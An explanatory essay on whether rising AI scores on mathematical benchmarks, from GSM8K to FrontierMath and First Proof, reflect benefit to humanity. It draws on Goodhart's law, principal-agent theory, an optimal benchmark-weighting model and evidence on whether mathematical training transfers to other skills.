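# Do Gains on Mathematical Benchmarks Track AI's Benefit to Humanity, and What Could Be Measured Instead?

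## How mathematics became a measure of progress in AI

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use the scores to compare models, and a public ranking of models by score is called a leaderboard. There are benchmarks for translation, programming, medical questions and much else. Mathematical benchmarks have a special standing because AI companies use them to show how far the technology has come, and because in a few years their tasks have moved from school arithmetic to conjectures that no mathematician had settled.

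Companies also present this progress as good for people at large. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, its October 2026 announcement of a large batch of new theorems, OpenAI wrote that it wanted the results to "push the frontier of human knowledge". It also said that it continues to test its models on mathematics because the tests help it develop tools for scientists sooner. Such announcements combine the claim that models have become much better at mathematics, which the record supports, with the claim that rising scores in mathematics are a sign of rising benefit to humanity, which needs a separate argument.

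### What a benchmark looks like

GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, shows how the scoring works. The science writer Benjamin Skuse gives a sample item in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Ali teaches one class with room for 120 students. John teaches two classes at another school, each with an eighth of that capacity. What is the combined capacity? Each of John's classes holds 15 students, so the answer is 120 + 30 = 150. A program compares the model's final number with the stored answer. A model that writes 150 earns the point regardless of its reasoning, and any other answer earns nothing. The score is the percentage of items answered correctly.

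A mathematical benchmark is useful only while models score differently on it. Most have saturated within a few years, meaning that leading models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

### From school problems to FrontierMath

Google DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset (2019) contained over 100 million questions that a computer generated from templates. Some of the best models of the day scored about 35 percent. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did badly because it answered without working through the intermediate steps. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini passed 90 percent in 2023.

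Models also came to solve most of the problems in GSM8K, which take a bright middle-school student two to eight steps. GPT-4 scored 92 percent. MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in 2021, remained difficult a little longer. Skuse reports that a computer science doctoral student scored around 40 percent on it, while the models of 2021 scored about 5 percent. In 2024 OpenAI's o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 94.8 percent.

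Developers then turned to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam used in selecting the United States Olympiad team. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to grade. The organisers write new questions each year, which reduces the risk that a model's training data contains the test's questions or answers, a problem known as contamination. In 2025 the leading models began to answer nearly every question on that year's exam.

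The International Mathematical Olympiad was a bigger step, because contestants must write proofs and somebody has to read them. Contestants get six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six, the equivalent of a silver medal, but people first translated the problems by hand into formal mathematical language, and one of the systems, AlphaProof, took three days over its three problems. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, a gold-medal score, working from the ordinary wording and within the time limits.

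Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, questioned the comparison with students in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. She pointed out that such models often generate several solutions and submit the one they grade highest, which is like letting a group of students confer and hand in their best paper. The Olympiad's president said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used. In a parallel test by the website MathArena, none of five publicly available models produced a complete solution. These objections concern whether the models had matched the students and what the public could then use, not whether the solutions were correct. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria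 they applied to the students.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, launched a harder test, FrontierMath, in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI. It later added a top level, Tier 4, whose hardest problems take a specialist days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model can reason at length and run Python code, up to a limit of a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). It must then submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The scoring is the same as in GSM8K, with one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, but the questions are harder.

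Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the Tier 4 problems, or 13 percent, in one run. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June 2026, Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of the whole FrontierMath collection, corrected 135 problems and dropped 12. Scores from before and after that date therefore come from different versions of the test. The earlier scores probably understate what the models could do, because a model that answered a faulty problem correctly would have been marked wrong.

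The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent on the corrected Tier 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6 percent for that model, which is 40 of the tier's 41 unpublished problems. On 12 September the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had since solved the last problem and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

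AI models reached high scores on FrontierMath sooner than forecast. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled every run by every model and found that 57 percent of the problems in the lower tiers had been solved at least once. Its rough estimate was that those models would solve less than 70 percent even with unlimited runs. That may well have been right about those models, but eight months later a new model scored 87 percent on the corrected version of those tiers.

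### Research problems

The older tests followed what Epoch AI calls a familiar recipe: the tasks are in text, an expert can do them in a few hours, the output is easy to grade, and human experts outperform the AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that this recipe no longer works and that designers must give up at least one of these four features. The two main lines of work since then have each given up a different one.

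First Proof, a project that a group of research mathematicians started in February 2026, gave up easy grading. Its questions come from the contributors' own research, and the contributors have already solved them with short proofs that they have never made public. The organisers therefore know that each question has an answer that no model has seen. Expert referees read the AI proofs much as they would a journal submission. In the first, informal round, unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved about half of the ten problems. In the second round, in June, the best system solved six according to Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, and "six or seven" according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The uncertainty comes from the grading standard, because a proof passed if its flaws were minor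 and easy to patch, and some proofs were borderline.

The third round took place in October 2026, and First Proof (2026) published the results. Thirty reviewers graded anonymised solutions, and wrong answers now lost points, which gave systems a reason to submit nothing when they had no proof. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven of the ten problems, for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that calls the same model repeatedly and checks its work, solved nine, for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), solved none. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, a fault that a count of correct answers would miss.

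The other line of work no longer relies on humans being better than AI, and uses problems that nobody has solved. These are hard to grade because there is no known answer to compare against. Epoch AI's first such benchmark, released in January 2026, avoided this difficulty by choosing problems whose solution is an object that a program can test, such as a matrix with certain properties. Most open problems don't fit this format because they require a proof of a general statement.

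FrontierMath Erdős, which followed in September, consists of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of such problems, picked them from the 652 that were still open. The model has one attempt at each statement, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other leading models solved none. Repeated attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

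Because the list of 68 problems was fixed in advance, failures are visible as well as successes. This addresses a complaint about the celebrated results of 2026, such as OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's point that nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many problems were tried. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that outsiders do not know what the announced results cost or how far human experts steered the search.

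By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) recorded 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI, and many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. That figure isn't directly comparable to Astra's 3 percent, because the 17 include work with no common budget or fixed number of attempts. Still, at the end of 2026, sets of unsolved problems are the only mathematical tests in this series with much room left above the best scores.

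### Why developers favour mathematics

Mathematics appeals to AI developers partly because computers can check many answers quickly. Checking a number takes a fraction of a second, so a developer can test every version of a model on thousands of questions. A computer can also check a proof written in Lean, more strictly than a human referee would, though a long proof takes more time. Few other fields allow automatic checking like this. Judging a legal brief or a lesson plan takes a skilled reader, and two readers may disagree.

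Math tests are also easy to make harder. Once models master competition problems, test-writers can move on to graduate problems and then to research problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives both reasons, that answers can be verified automatically and that the hardest problems reach the limit of human knowledge.

The remaining reason is that a single false step spoils a proof, which makes long proofs a severe test of reliability. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, a 100-step proof comes out wholly correct with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. If it gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, the probability is about 90 percent. Small gains in accuracy at each step therefore produce large gains in correct proofs, and a model that completes long proofs correctly must be making few errors or catching the ones it makes.

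Automatic checking, however, can require much longer proofs. OpenAI's argument against the unit distance conjecture filled 18 pages of ordinary prose. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model could therefore find a correct argument for an Erdős problem and still score zero because it ran out of money while translating it into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

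This concern is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A Lean benchmark measures a mixture of mathematical ability and skill at writing Lean. GSM8K measures the ability to reach a final number, which usually but not always goes with sound reasoning. Mathematical benchmarks are much further from measuring benefit to humanity, since the reasons above all concern how easy mathematics is to test, not how much people need it.

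### What it would mean for scores to track benefit

Nobody has a direct measure of benefit to humanity, so people measure something else as a proxy. Saying that a proxy "tracks" the benefit can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

In the weakest sense, mathematical scores track benefit if the two rise together. This would be unsurprising even if mathematics did nobody any good, because two quantities that both grow over the same five years will correlate almost regardless of what connects them. Developers have spent more each year on computing power and data, which improve models at many tasks at once. Mathematical scores and, say, the quality of translations could both rise for that reason, without either influencing the other.

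The causal sense is stronger. If a developer improves only a model's mathematics and people end up better off than they would have been with the unimproved model, then gains in mathematical skill cause gains in benefit. Establishing this requires comparing cases that differ in mathematical skill but are otherwise alike, so a chart of past scores is not enough.

The most demanding sense of "track" is that scores and benefit stay linked even when developers aim at the score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. A developer who wants a better result on GSM8K could train a model on many word problems of the same type. The score would go up, but it would become a poorer guide to how the model handles anything else. Correlation may be enough for somebody reading a chart of past results,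 but a company deciding what to train its next model on, or a government deciding what to reward, needs the link to hold after the score becomes a target.

### Three routes from mathematical skill to benefit

Better mathematics could plausibly help people in three ways, and the following sections compare each with the evidence.

The theorems themselves may be useful. Results in number theory have ended up in cryptography, and results about algorithms can make software faster. This benefit depends on which problems a model solves and whether anybody uses the answers. Benchmarks are a rough guide to that benefit, because their designers choose problems by other standards. For the 68 Erdős problems, Bloom required that a solution deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. That is a reasonable test of mathematical importance, but a problem can pass it without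 having any foreseeable use outside mathematics.

Alternatively, the skill may transfer, meaning that training on mathematics improves performance on other kinds of tasks. The hope is that a model trained to reason through long proofs will also be better at finding a fault in a program or weighing a diagnosis. Proofs require reliability, which is a reason to expect some transfer. But mathematics supplies complete premises and a definite standard of correctness, and a doctor or a lawyer often has neither, so the skill may not carry over. Finding out whether it does requires measuring performance on those other tasks as well as on mathematics.

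The last possibility is that the score guides research well, even if no one ever needs the theorems. A developer compares two training methods, keeps the one that gives better mathematics, and finds that it makes the model better in general. GPT-3's failure on the Mathematics Dataset, for example, revealed a weakness in multistep reasoning that matters well outside mathematics, and a developer could use that kind of signal. This route requires the most of the benchmark because the developer is selecting methods by their scores, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. It works only if the link between score and benefit still holds when methods are selected this way.

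## Theory: what happens when a benchmark becomes a target

Economists studied imperfect targets long before AI companies had leaderboards. In their standard model, a principal wants a job done and an agent puts in the effort to do it. The principal cannot see how hard the agent works, so pay has to depend on results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what the principal should reward when a job has several parts and the results show performance on only some of them.

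AI labs face a loose version of such a contract. Nobody pays them per benchmark point, but a high score helps sell a model. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work that found an association between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI advertised its o3 model in late 2024 partly by its score on FrontierMath.

### Paying teachers by test scores

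Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even when teachers respond strongly to money and the tests measure basic skills accurately.

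Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2), and the test measures only basic skills. The best bonus per point of test score is then

α = (B<sub>1</sub> − B<sub>2</sub>C<sub>12</sub>/C<sub>22</sub>) / (1 + rσ²(C<sub>11</sub> − C<sub>12</sub>²/C<sub>22</sub>)).

B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> are the value to the school of a little more effort on each task. C<sub>11</sub> and C<sub>22</sub> measure how quickly each kind of effort gets harder for the teacher as they do more of it, and C<sub>12</sub> measures how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the test is noisy (a large σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (a large r), because tying pay to a noisy test makes the teacher's income uncertain.

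In the numerator, C<sub>12</sub> is positive if the two tasks compete for the teacher's time, and the bonus has to fall by the value of the thinking skills that it drives out. If that loss is large enough, the best bonus is zero. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, C<sub>12</sub> is negative and the bonus should rise. Whether to reward the measurable task therefore depends on how it interacts with the unmeasured tasks. For AI, the corresponding question is whether work on mathematics draws effort away from other skills or improves them too.

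Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any bonus does harm. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure care, and a job done without any care is worthless. Any reward for speed leads the builder to put all effort into speed. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to favour speed or care, and will divide the time between them as the homeowner asks. This result assumes that the builder does a fair amount of work without a bonus. That seems reasonable for AI companies, which would still have customers to please without leaderboards.

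### Four ways for a score to go wrong

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four occur with mathematical benchmarks, but they need different remedies.

Regressional Goodhart arises because a score is the quality of interest plus some error, so the highest score tends to reflect good luck as well as high quality. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each with an 80 percent chance of answering any AIME question correctly, and publishes the best result. Each version averages 12 correct answers out of 15, but the best of the ten results averages just over 14, although all ten versions are equally good at mathematics.

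*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest variant to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the error can lower their estimate to match. To do this with AIME scores, though, the reader would need to know how many versions the developer tried. The damage also depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the effect is very weak when errors follow a normal distribution. When very large errors are common enough, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower true quality. Leaked test answers could plausibly produce errors like that, since most models would gain nothing and a few would gain a lot.

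Extremal Goodhart occurs when a score moves into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. A saturated benchmark such as AIME 2025 likewise understates the ability of models that have outgrown it. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which combines benchmark scores into an economic index, would therefore retire any benchmark on which the top five models average more than 90 percent.

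The relationship between scores and usefulness can also change while a benchmark still measures mathematical ability accurately. A model that learns to solve GSM8K's school-level problems can check a loan repayment or scale a recipe, which many people need. Few people need answers to the specialist problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4. Someone who extrapolated from the years of school-level benchmarks, when scores and usefulness rose together, could easily overestimate how much later gains helped most users.

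In the causal variant, someone raises the score without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking technique. Scores on two different tests were correlated partly because some pupils were good at tests in general. Once every pupil has learned the technique, a score on one test predicts less about the score on the other.

Training a model on problems that closely resemble GSM8K has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in 2024 by comparing models' scores on GSM8K and GSM1k, a version free of contamination. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that some models did up to 8 percent better on GSM8K. This distortion is fairly small. Most of the skill those models showed on GSM8K carried over to problems they had not seen, so the score was still useful, though less accurate.

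Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with aims of its own. If a school uses grades only to decide which pupils need help, a teacher who alters them merely spoils the school's information. But if the school bases teachers' pay on grades, teachers have a motive to alter them. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, caught in 1989 giving pupils test answers to improve a performance rating.

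AI labs have more subtle options. They can choose training examples that closely resemble the test, which *The Benchmark Trap* treats as nearly the same as memorising it. They can also enter different versions of a model for different tests. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company did this with Llama 4 in 2025 and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

A lab can also try to influence which tests exist. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues formally that firms gain from steering benchmark design towards their own strengths, and gain more as the stakes rise. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath gave it such an incentive, but that is not evidence that it steered the choice of problems.

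*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* studies how much cheating it would take to come first on a leaderboard. It treats the leaderboard as an election in which the datasets are the voters and the models are the candidates, so training on a dataset is like bribing a voter. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the least cheating needed to win, but the researchers could compute it exactly for any particular suite of tests. The mathematical difficulty therefore gives a real leaderboard little protection.

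*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen et al., 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models a designer who chooses how to run the evaluation and several developers who then decide how much to spend on inflating their scores. It concludes that current evaluations create bad incentives but that a designer can remove them, so that the ranking follows the models' underlying quality. Even so, a correct ranking of models by mathematical ability does not measure how much people need that ability.

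### A model of how to weight a benchmark

Most benchmarks weight every question equally. In the working paper *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (May 2026), Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues ask what weights would serve society best, given that a lab will respond to whatever weights the designer picks. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with the benchmark designer as principal and the lab as agent.

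The lab chooses amounts of several activities, such as pretraining (the initial training on a huge body of text), fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. Call the list of amounts a. The results on the benchmark's items form another list, y, where

y = Aa + ε.

The matrix A is a table of how many points a unit of each activity adds to each item. The term ε is luck, meaning the randomness in both training and testing, and it averages out to zero. A second table, Σ, records how much luck varies on each item and whether luck on different items tends to move together.

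The designer publishes a single score, s = vᵀy, which is the sum of the results in y, each multiplied by its weight in v.

Effort costs the lab ½aᵀCa, where C is a table of how expensive the activities are. The cost grows with the square of effort, so each further unit costs more than the last. The lab also dislikes uncertainty, to a degree that the number r measures. Under the model's assumptions about risk, this means that the lab chooses a to maximise

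vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv,

which is the expected score minus the cost of effort and a penalty for the variance of the score. The penalty does not contain a, so the lab cannot reduce its risk by working more or less. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives Aᵀv = Ca. In words, the lab expands each activity until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the score. The solution is a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv.

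Substituting this effort into the first equation gives the expected improvement on the items, Aa* = Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. Haupt and colleagues call M improvability. Each diagonal entry is the improvement on an item per unit of weight the designer places on it, and each off-diagonal entry is the improvement on one item per unit of weight on another. The cost of the lab's effort is ½vᵀMv.

Society values improvement on the items by a list of welfare weights, w. A welfare weight is what a point of improvement on a task is worth to society. The designer wants to maximise the value of the improvements after subtracting what they cost:

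W(v) = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv.

The last term is there because a lab that dislikes risk needs a higher expected return before it invests in an uncertain target. A noisy benchmark is an expensive incentive. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives Mw − Mv − rΣv = 0, and rearranging gives the best weights:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

If the items are independent, each has its own formula. An item with welfare weight w, improvability x and noise s should get the weight w × x/(x + rs). The fraction is always below one, so noise lowers an item's weight below its welfare weight. This reduction is smaller for items that are easier to improve. An item that labs can no longer improve has x close to zero and should get almost no weight, which is an argument for retiring saturated tests.

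### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has two independent items, mathematics and health advice, and r = 1. Society values a point of progress in health advice five times as much as a point in mathematics. But mathematics is four times as easy to improve, and its score has a quarter as much noise.

| | Mathematics | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare weight | 0.2 | 1 |
| Improvability | 4 | 1 |
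| Noise | 0.5 | 2 |
| Best equal weight | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Optimal weight | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Improvement under equal weights | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Improvement under optimal weights | 0.71 | 0.33 |

The optimal weights are 0.2 × 4/(4 + 0.5) = 0.18 and 1 × 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. If the weights must be equal, the best weight is 0.24, which is the sum of improvability times welfare weight over both items (1.8) divided by the sum of improvability and noise over both items (7.5). Each item improves by its weight times its improvability.

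Moving from equal to optimal weights reduces the improvement in mathematics and increases the improvement in health advice. Mathematics still improves more than twice as much, because it is easier to improve. Faster progress in mathematics than in health advice therefore does not prove that anyone has set the wrong priorities, since it would also happen under the optimal weights.

In this example, reweighting raises total welfare W only from 0.216 to 0.238, about 10 percent. Measuring health advice better would raise it far more. If the noise in measuring health advice fell from 2 to 0.5, the same as for mathematics, its optimal weight would double to 0.67 and W would reach 0.40. On these numbers, finding a reliable test of something valuable is more useful than adjusting the weights on existing tests.

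The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that the two items are independent. Suppose everything else stays the same, but training for mathematics also helps with health advice, so that a unit of weight on mathematics raises mathematics by 4 and health advice by 1. The off-diagonal entry of M is then +1. If the two instead compete for the same computing power and staff, the entry could be −1.

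| Effect of each item's weight on the other item | Optimal weight, mathematics | Optimal weight, health advice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (they compete) | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| +1 (they help each other) | 0.34 | 0.29 |

If training on mathematics competes strongly with training on health advice, the designer should almost ignore mathematics. If it transfers to health advice just as strongly, mathematics deserves more weight than health advice, even though society values it only a fifth as much. Whether the two compete or transfer corresponds to the sign of Holmstrom and Milgrom's C<sub>12</sub>, which can't be derived from theory and has to be measured in AI models.

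### Gaming and rivalry

Haupt and colleagues simplify their model by attaching society's benefit to the item scores themselves, which leaves out much of what Manheim and Garrabrant worried about. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version, the school benefits from the teacher's effort and the test score is only a signal of it, so a teacher can raise the score without teaching anything. In Haupt and colleagues' model, a lab that raised its score by memorising answers would count as having produced the benefit. The formula corrects for rewarding the wrong tasks and for noise, but not for cheating.

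The basic model also has only one lab, whereas real labs compete. In an appendix, Haupt and colleagues let two identical labs compete for a prize that goes to the higher score. The formula keeps its shape, but a different number replaces r, and it is negative when the prize is large compared with the noise and the social value at stake. Competition then leads the labs to put in more effort than the improvements are worth, so the best response is to shift weight towards noisy items, which weakens the incentive. In the invented benchmark, that would shift weight further towards health advice.

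Real labs also differ from one another. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model several labs that each divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and coding to beat the others as often as possible. Labs that turn investment into skill in the same way can end up with the same mix of strengths, while labs with different talents may specialise. In one example with two labs, each is four times as productive in its own speciality as in the other's, and invests only in its own.

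They compared this with data from LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers, covering 422 models between March 2024 and September 2026. Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. Each additional 10 points of gap to the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent from July 2024 to September 2026. Some differences lasted, however. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was either above average in every quarter or below average in every quarter. Models from Google and Meta tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics.

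This pattern fits the idea that labs respond to leaderboard incentives, but Raman and colleagues caution that their data do not show the leaderboard caused it. A lab that is behind would probably catch up anyway, because copying a known method is easier than inventing one. Publication records can help answer the separate question of whether researchers as a whole follow benchmarks.

### Asking workers what mathematics is worth

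Haupt and colleagues needed values for w to use the formula, so they turned to WORKBank, a survey of what workers want from AI. Shao, Zope and colleagues (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025) collected the answers between January and May 2025 from 1,500 workers in 104 occupations, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, the research site Prolific, and LinkedIn. Workers rated 844 tasks in all, and each worker rated only tasks they knew from their own job. One task for credit analysts, for example, is judging the risk of a loan from financial statements.

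Each worker answered two main questions on a five-point scale: how much they would want an AI system to do the task entirely for them, and how much collaboration between them and the AI the task would need. Before answering the first, they considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. The average desire for automation was above the middle of the scale for 46.1 percent of tasks.

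Haupt and colleagues linked benchmark questions to job tasks through 24 broad work activities from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, such as processing information or scheduling work. The automation value of an activity is the share of its tasks that workers rated at 3.5 or higher on average. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, then ranked the five activities that each benchmark question draws on most. The question's welfare score for automation is the weighted sum of those activities' automation values, with a weight of 1 for the top activity, 1/2 for the second, and so on down to 1/5 for the fifth. A parallel score covers augmentation, in which people keep working alongside the AI.

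One sample question in the instructions to the judge is when three bells that ring every 36, 40 and 48 seconds will next ring together. The model answer given to the judge lists solving problems first, then processing information, analysing data, scheduling work and estimating quantities. Counting this puzzle as practice in scheduling work is somewhat generous, and the welfare scores depend on many similar judgements.

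The questions came from OLMES, a collection of older multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, school science, common sense and mathematics. Haupt and colleagues plotted the two welfare scores for 317 questions. Eight were on the frontier, meaning that no other question beat them on one score without losing to them on the other. None of the 52 mathematics questions was among the eight.

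That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because only eight questions reached the frontier and 257 of the 265 general-knowledge questions missed it too. If the eight had been chosen at random, they would still have included no mathematics questions nearly a quarter of the time. Better evidence is that mathematics questions scored lower across almost the whole range. The difference was clear for augmentation (p < 0.001) and borderline for automation (p = 0.044). The rest of the collection did not match workers' wishes well either. Only 6 percent of the links in the automation ranking went to activities where workers favour both automation and collaboration.

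### How far to trust the audit

Workers' preferences are a defensible starting point for w, but Haupt and colleagues say they are not the whole of social welfare. They leave out long-run innovation and the preferences of consumers, students and scientists, among others. Leaving out long-run innovation is a serious problem for mathematics, because the main argument for valuing new theorems is that they may be useful years later, to people who cannot yet name the use. No survey about current job tasks could detect that. If society valued mathematics as highly as health advice in the invented benchmark, with a welfare weight of 1, its optimal weight would be 0.89, against 0.33 for health advice. In the model, a dispute about mathematics becomes a dispute about its welfare weight, and WORKBank supplies only one estimate of that weight. Other proposals for setting welfare weights start from personal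 well-being or social goals.

The estimate itself also has problems. The collaboration question asks how much human involvement a task needs, but the audit treats the answers as how much involvement workers want, which can differ. Within each activity, every task counts equally, regardless of how many people do it. The answers also date from early 2025. AI experts whom Shao and colleagues consulted at the time rated mathematicians as one of only two occupations in which most tasks needed essential human involvement. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving most of First Proof's research problems on its own. The audit doesn't use the experts' ratings, but workers formed their preferences in view of the same early systems.

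The AI judge is another weak point. On a test set of 28 questions, Claude agreed only moderately with two human annotators, about as well as they agreed with each other. When Haupt and colleagues replaced Claude with GPT-5.2, the new ranking of questions correlated with the old one at 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for augmentation, where 1 would mean an identical order. The finding about mathematics held up better than the ranking as a whole. On the 28 questions, no mathematics question reached the frontier under either annotator's judgement or Claude's. But the size of the gap varied a good deal, and by one annotator's ranking general knowledge beat mathematics on augmentation by only 0.09 points.

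The questions are also very different from the mathematical results that companies now announce. One asks for the average speed of a plane, and another asks for the number of matches in a knockout tournament. A low welfare score for such questions is weak evidence about the value of research-level proofs, which might be much higher or much lower.

Haupt and colleagues estimated the other two quantities in the formula, noise and improvability, from small models. For noise, they compared eight training runs of a model with 410 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), several orders of magnitude fewer than leading systems have. Results on questions from MathQA, a set of word problems, looked stable across the runs, largely because the model was close to guessing and failed in the same way every time.

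The improvability estimates came from a family of models with 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the questions, at a median of $8,500 per unit of improvement, compared with $250,000 for the questions where pretraining was cheapest. The fine-tuning examples were all mathematics problems, and the reinforcement learning also used mathematics. The estimated cost of improving performance on a philosophy question by these methods is therefore the cost of doing so by teaching the model mathematics.

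The researchers also dropped questions on which more training lowered the score and questions that models almost always or almost never answered correctly, 16.4 percent in total. If mathematics training makes a model worse at something else, the evidence would be among the dropped questions. They did not calculate a full set of optimal weights, which would have required the off-diagonal entries of M.

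## Tests of models alone: does mathematical skill carry over to other work?

Hardly anyone needs the answer to a competition problem, so the case for mathematics usually rests on what else a model gains by learning to solve it. In April 2026 two OpenAI researchers who had worked as academic mathematicians, Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, discussed this on the OpenAI Podcast, in *What happens now that AI is good at math?*

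Bubeck argues that to solve hard mathematical problems, a model must be able to correct its own mistakes, because these problems take days, weeks or sometimes years of consistent thought and one mistake destroys the whole proof. OpenAI hopes that this ability will generalise to other fields, much as school mathematics trains children to think logically even if they never prove a theorem.

The premises about proofs are sound, but whether training on mathematics produces self-correction depends on what the developer rewards. In the published experiments described below, the training program checks only the final answer, so a model that makes a mistake and still gets the right answer earns the full reward. Bubeck hopes that self-correction will carry over to other fields, and the comparison with schoolchildren is a reason to test whether it does.

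Bubeck also said he expects similar progress in every science because OpenAI's training methods are general, and that mathematics shows it first because its answers are easy to check. On this view, progress in mathematics would be an early sign of what the same methods can do elsewhere, even if mathematical skill itself does not transfer. Developers would still need suitable training material and a way to grade answers in those fields.

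### Training a model only on mathematics

The direct test of transfer is to train a model only on mathematics and see how its other skills change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. They trained copies of the model on the same problems in two ways. One copy was fine-tuned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, while another wrote its own solutions and learned by reinforcement learning.

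Both copies became much better at mathematics. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the original model scored 60 percent, the imitating copy 85 percent and the rewarded copy 88 percent. Outside mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 30 to 41 percent and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 43 to 58 percent, but on medical exam questions only from 38 to 40 percent. Imitation helped almost as much with science, but the programming score fell to 22 percent and the score for following instructions fell from 69 to 42 percent. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two methods among more than 20 models that other groups had released.

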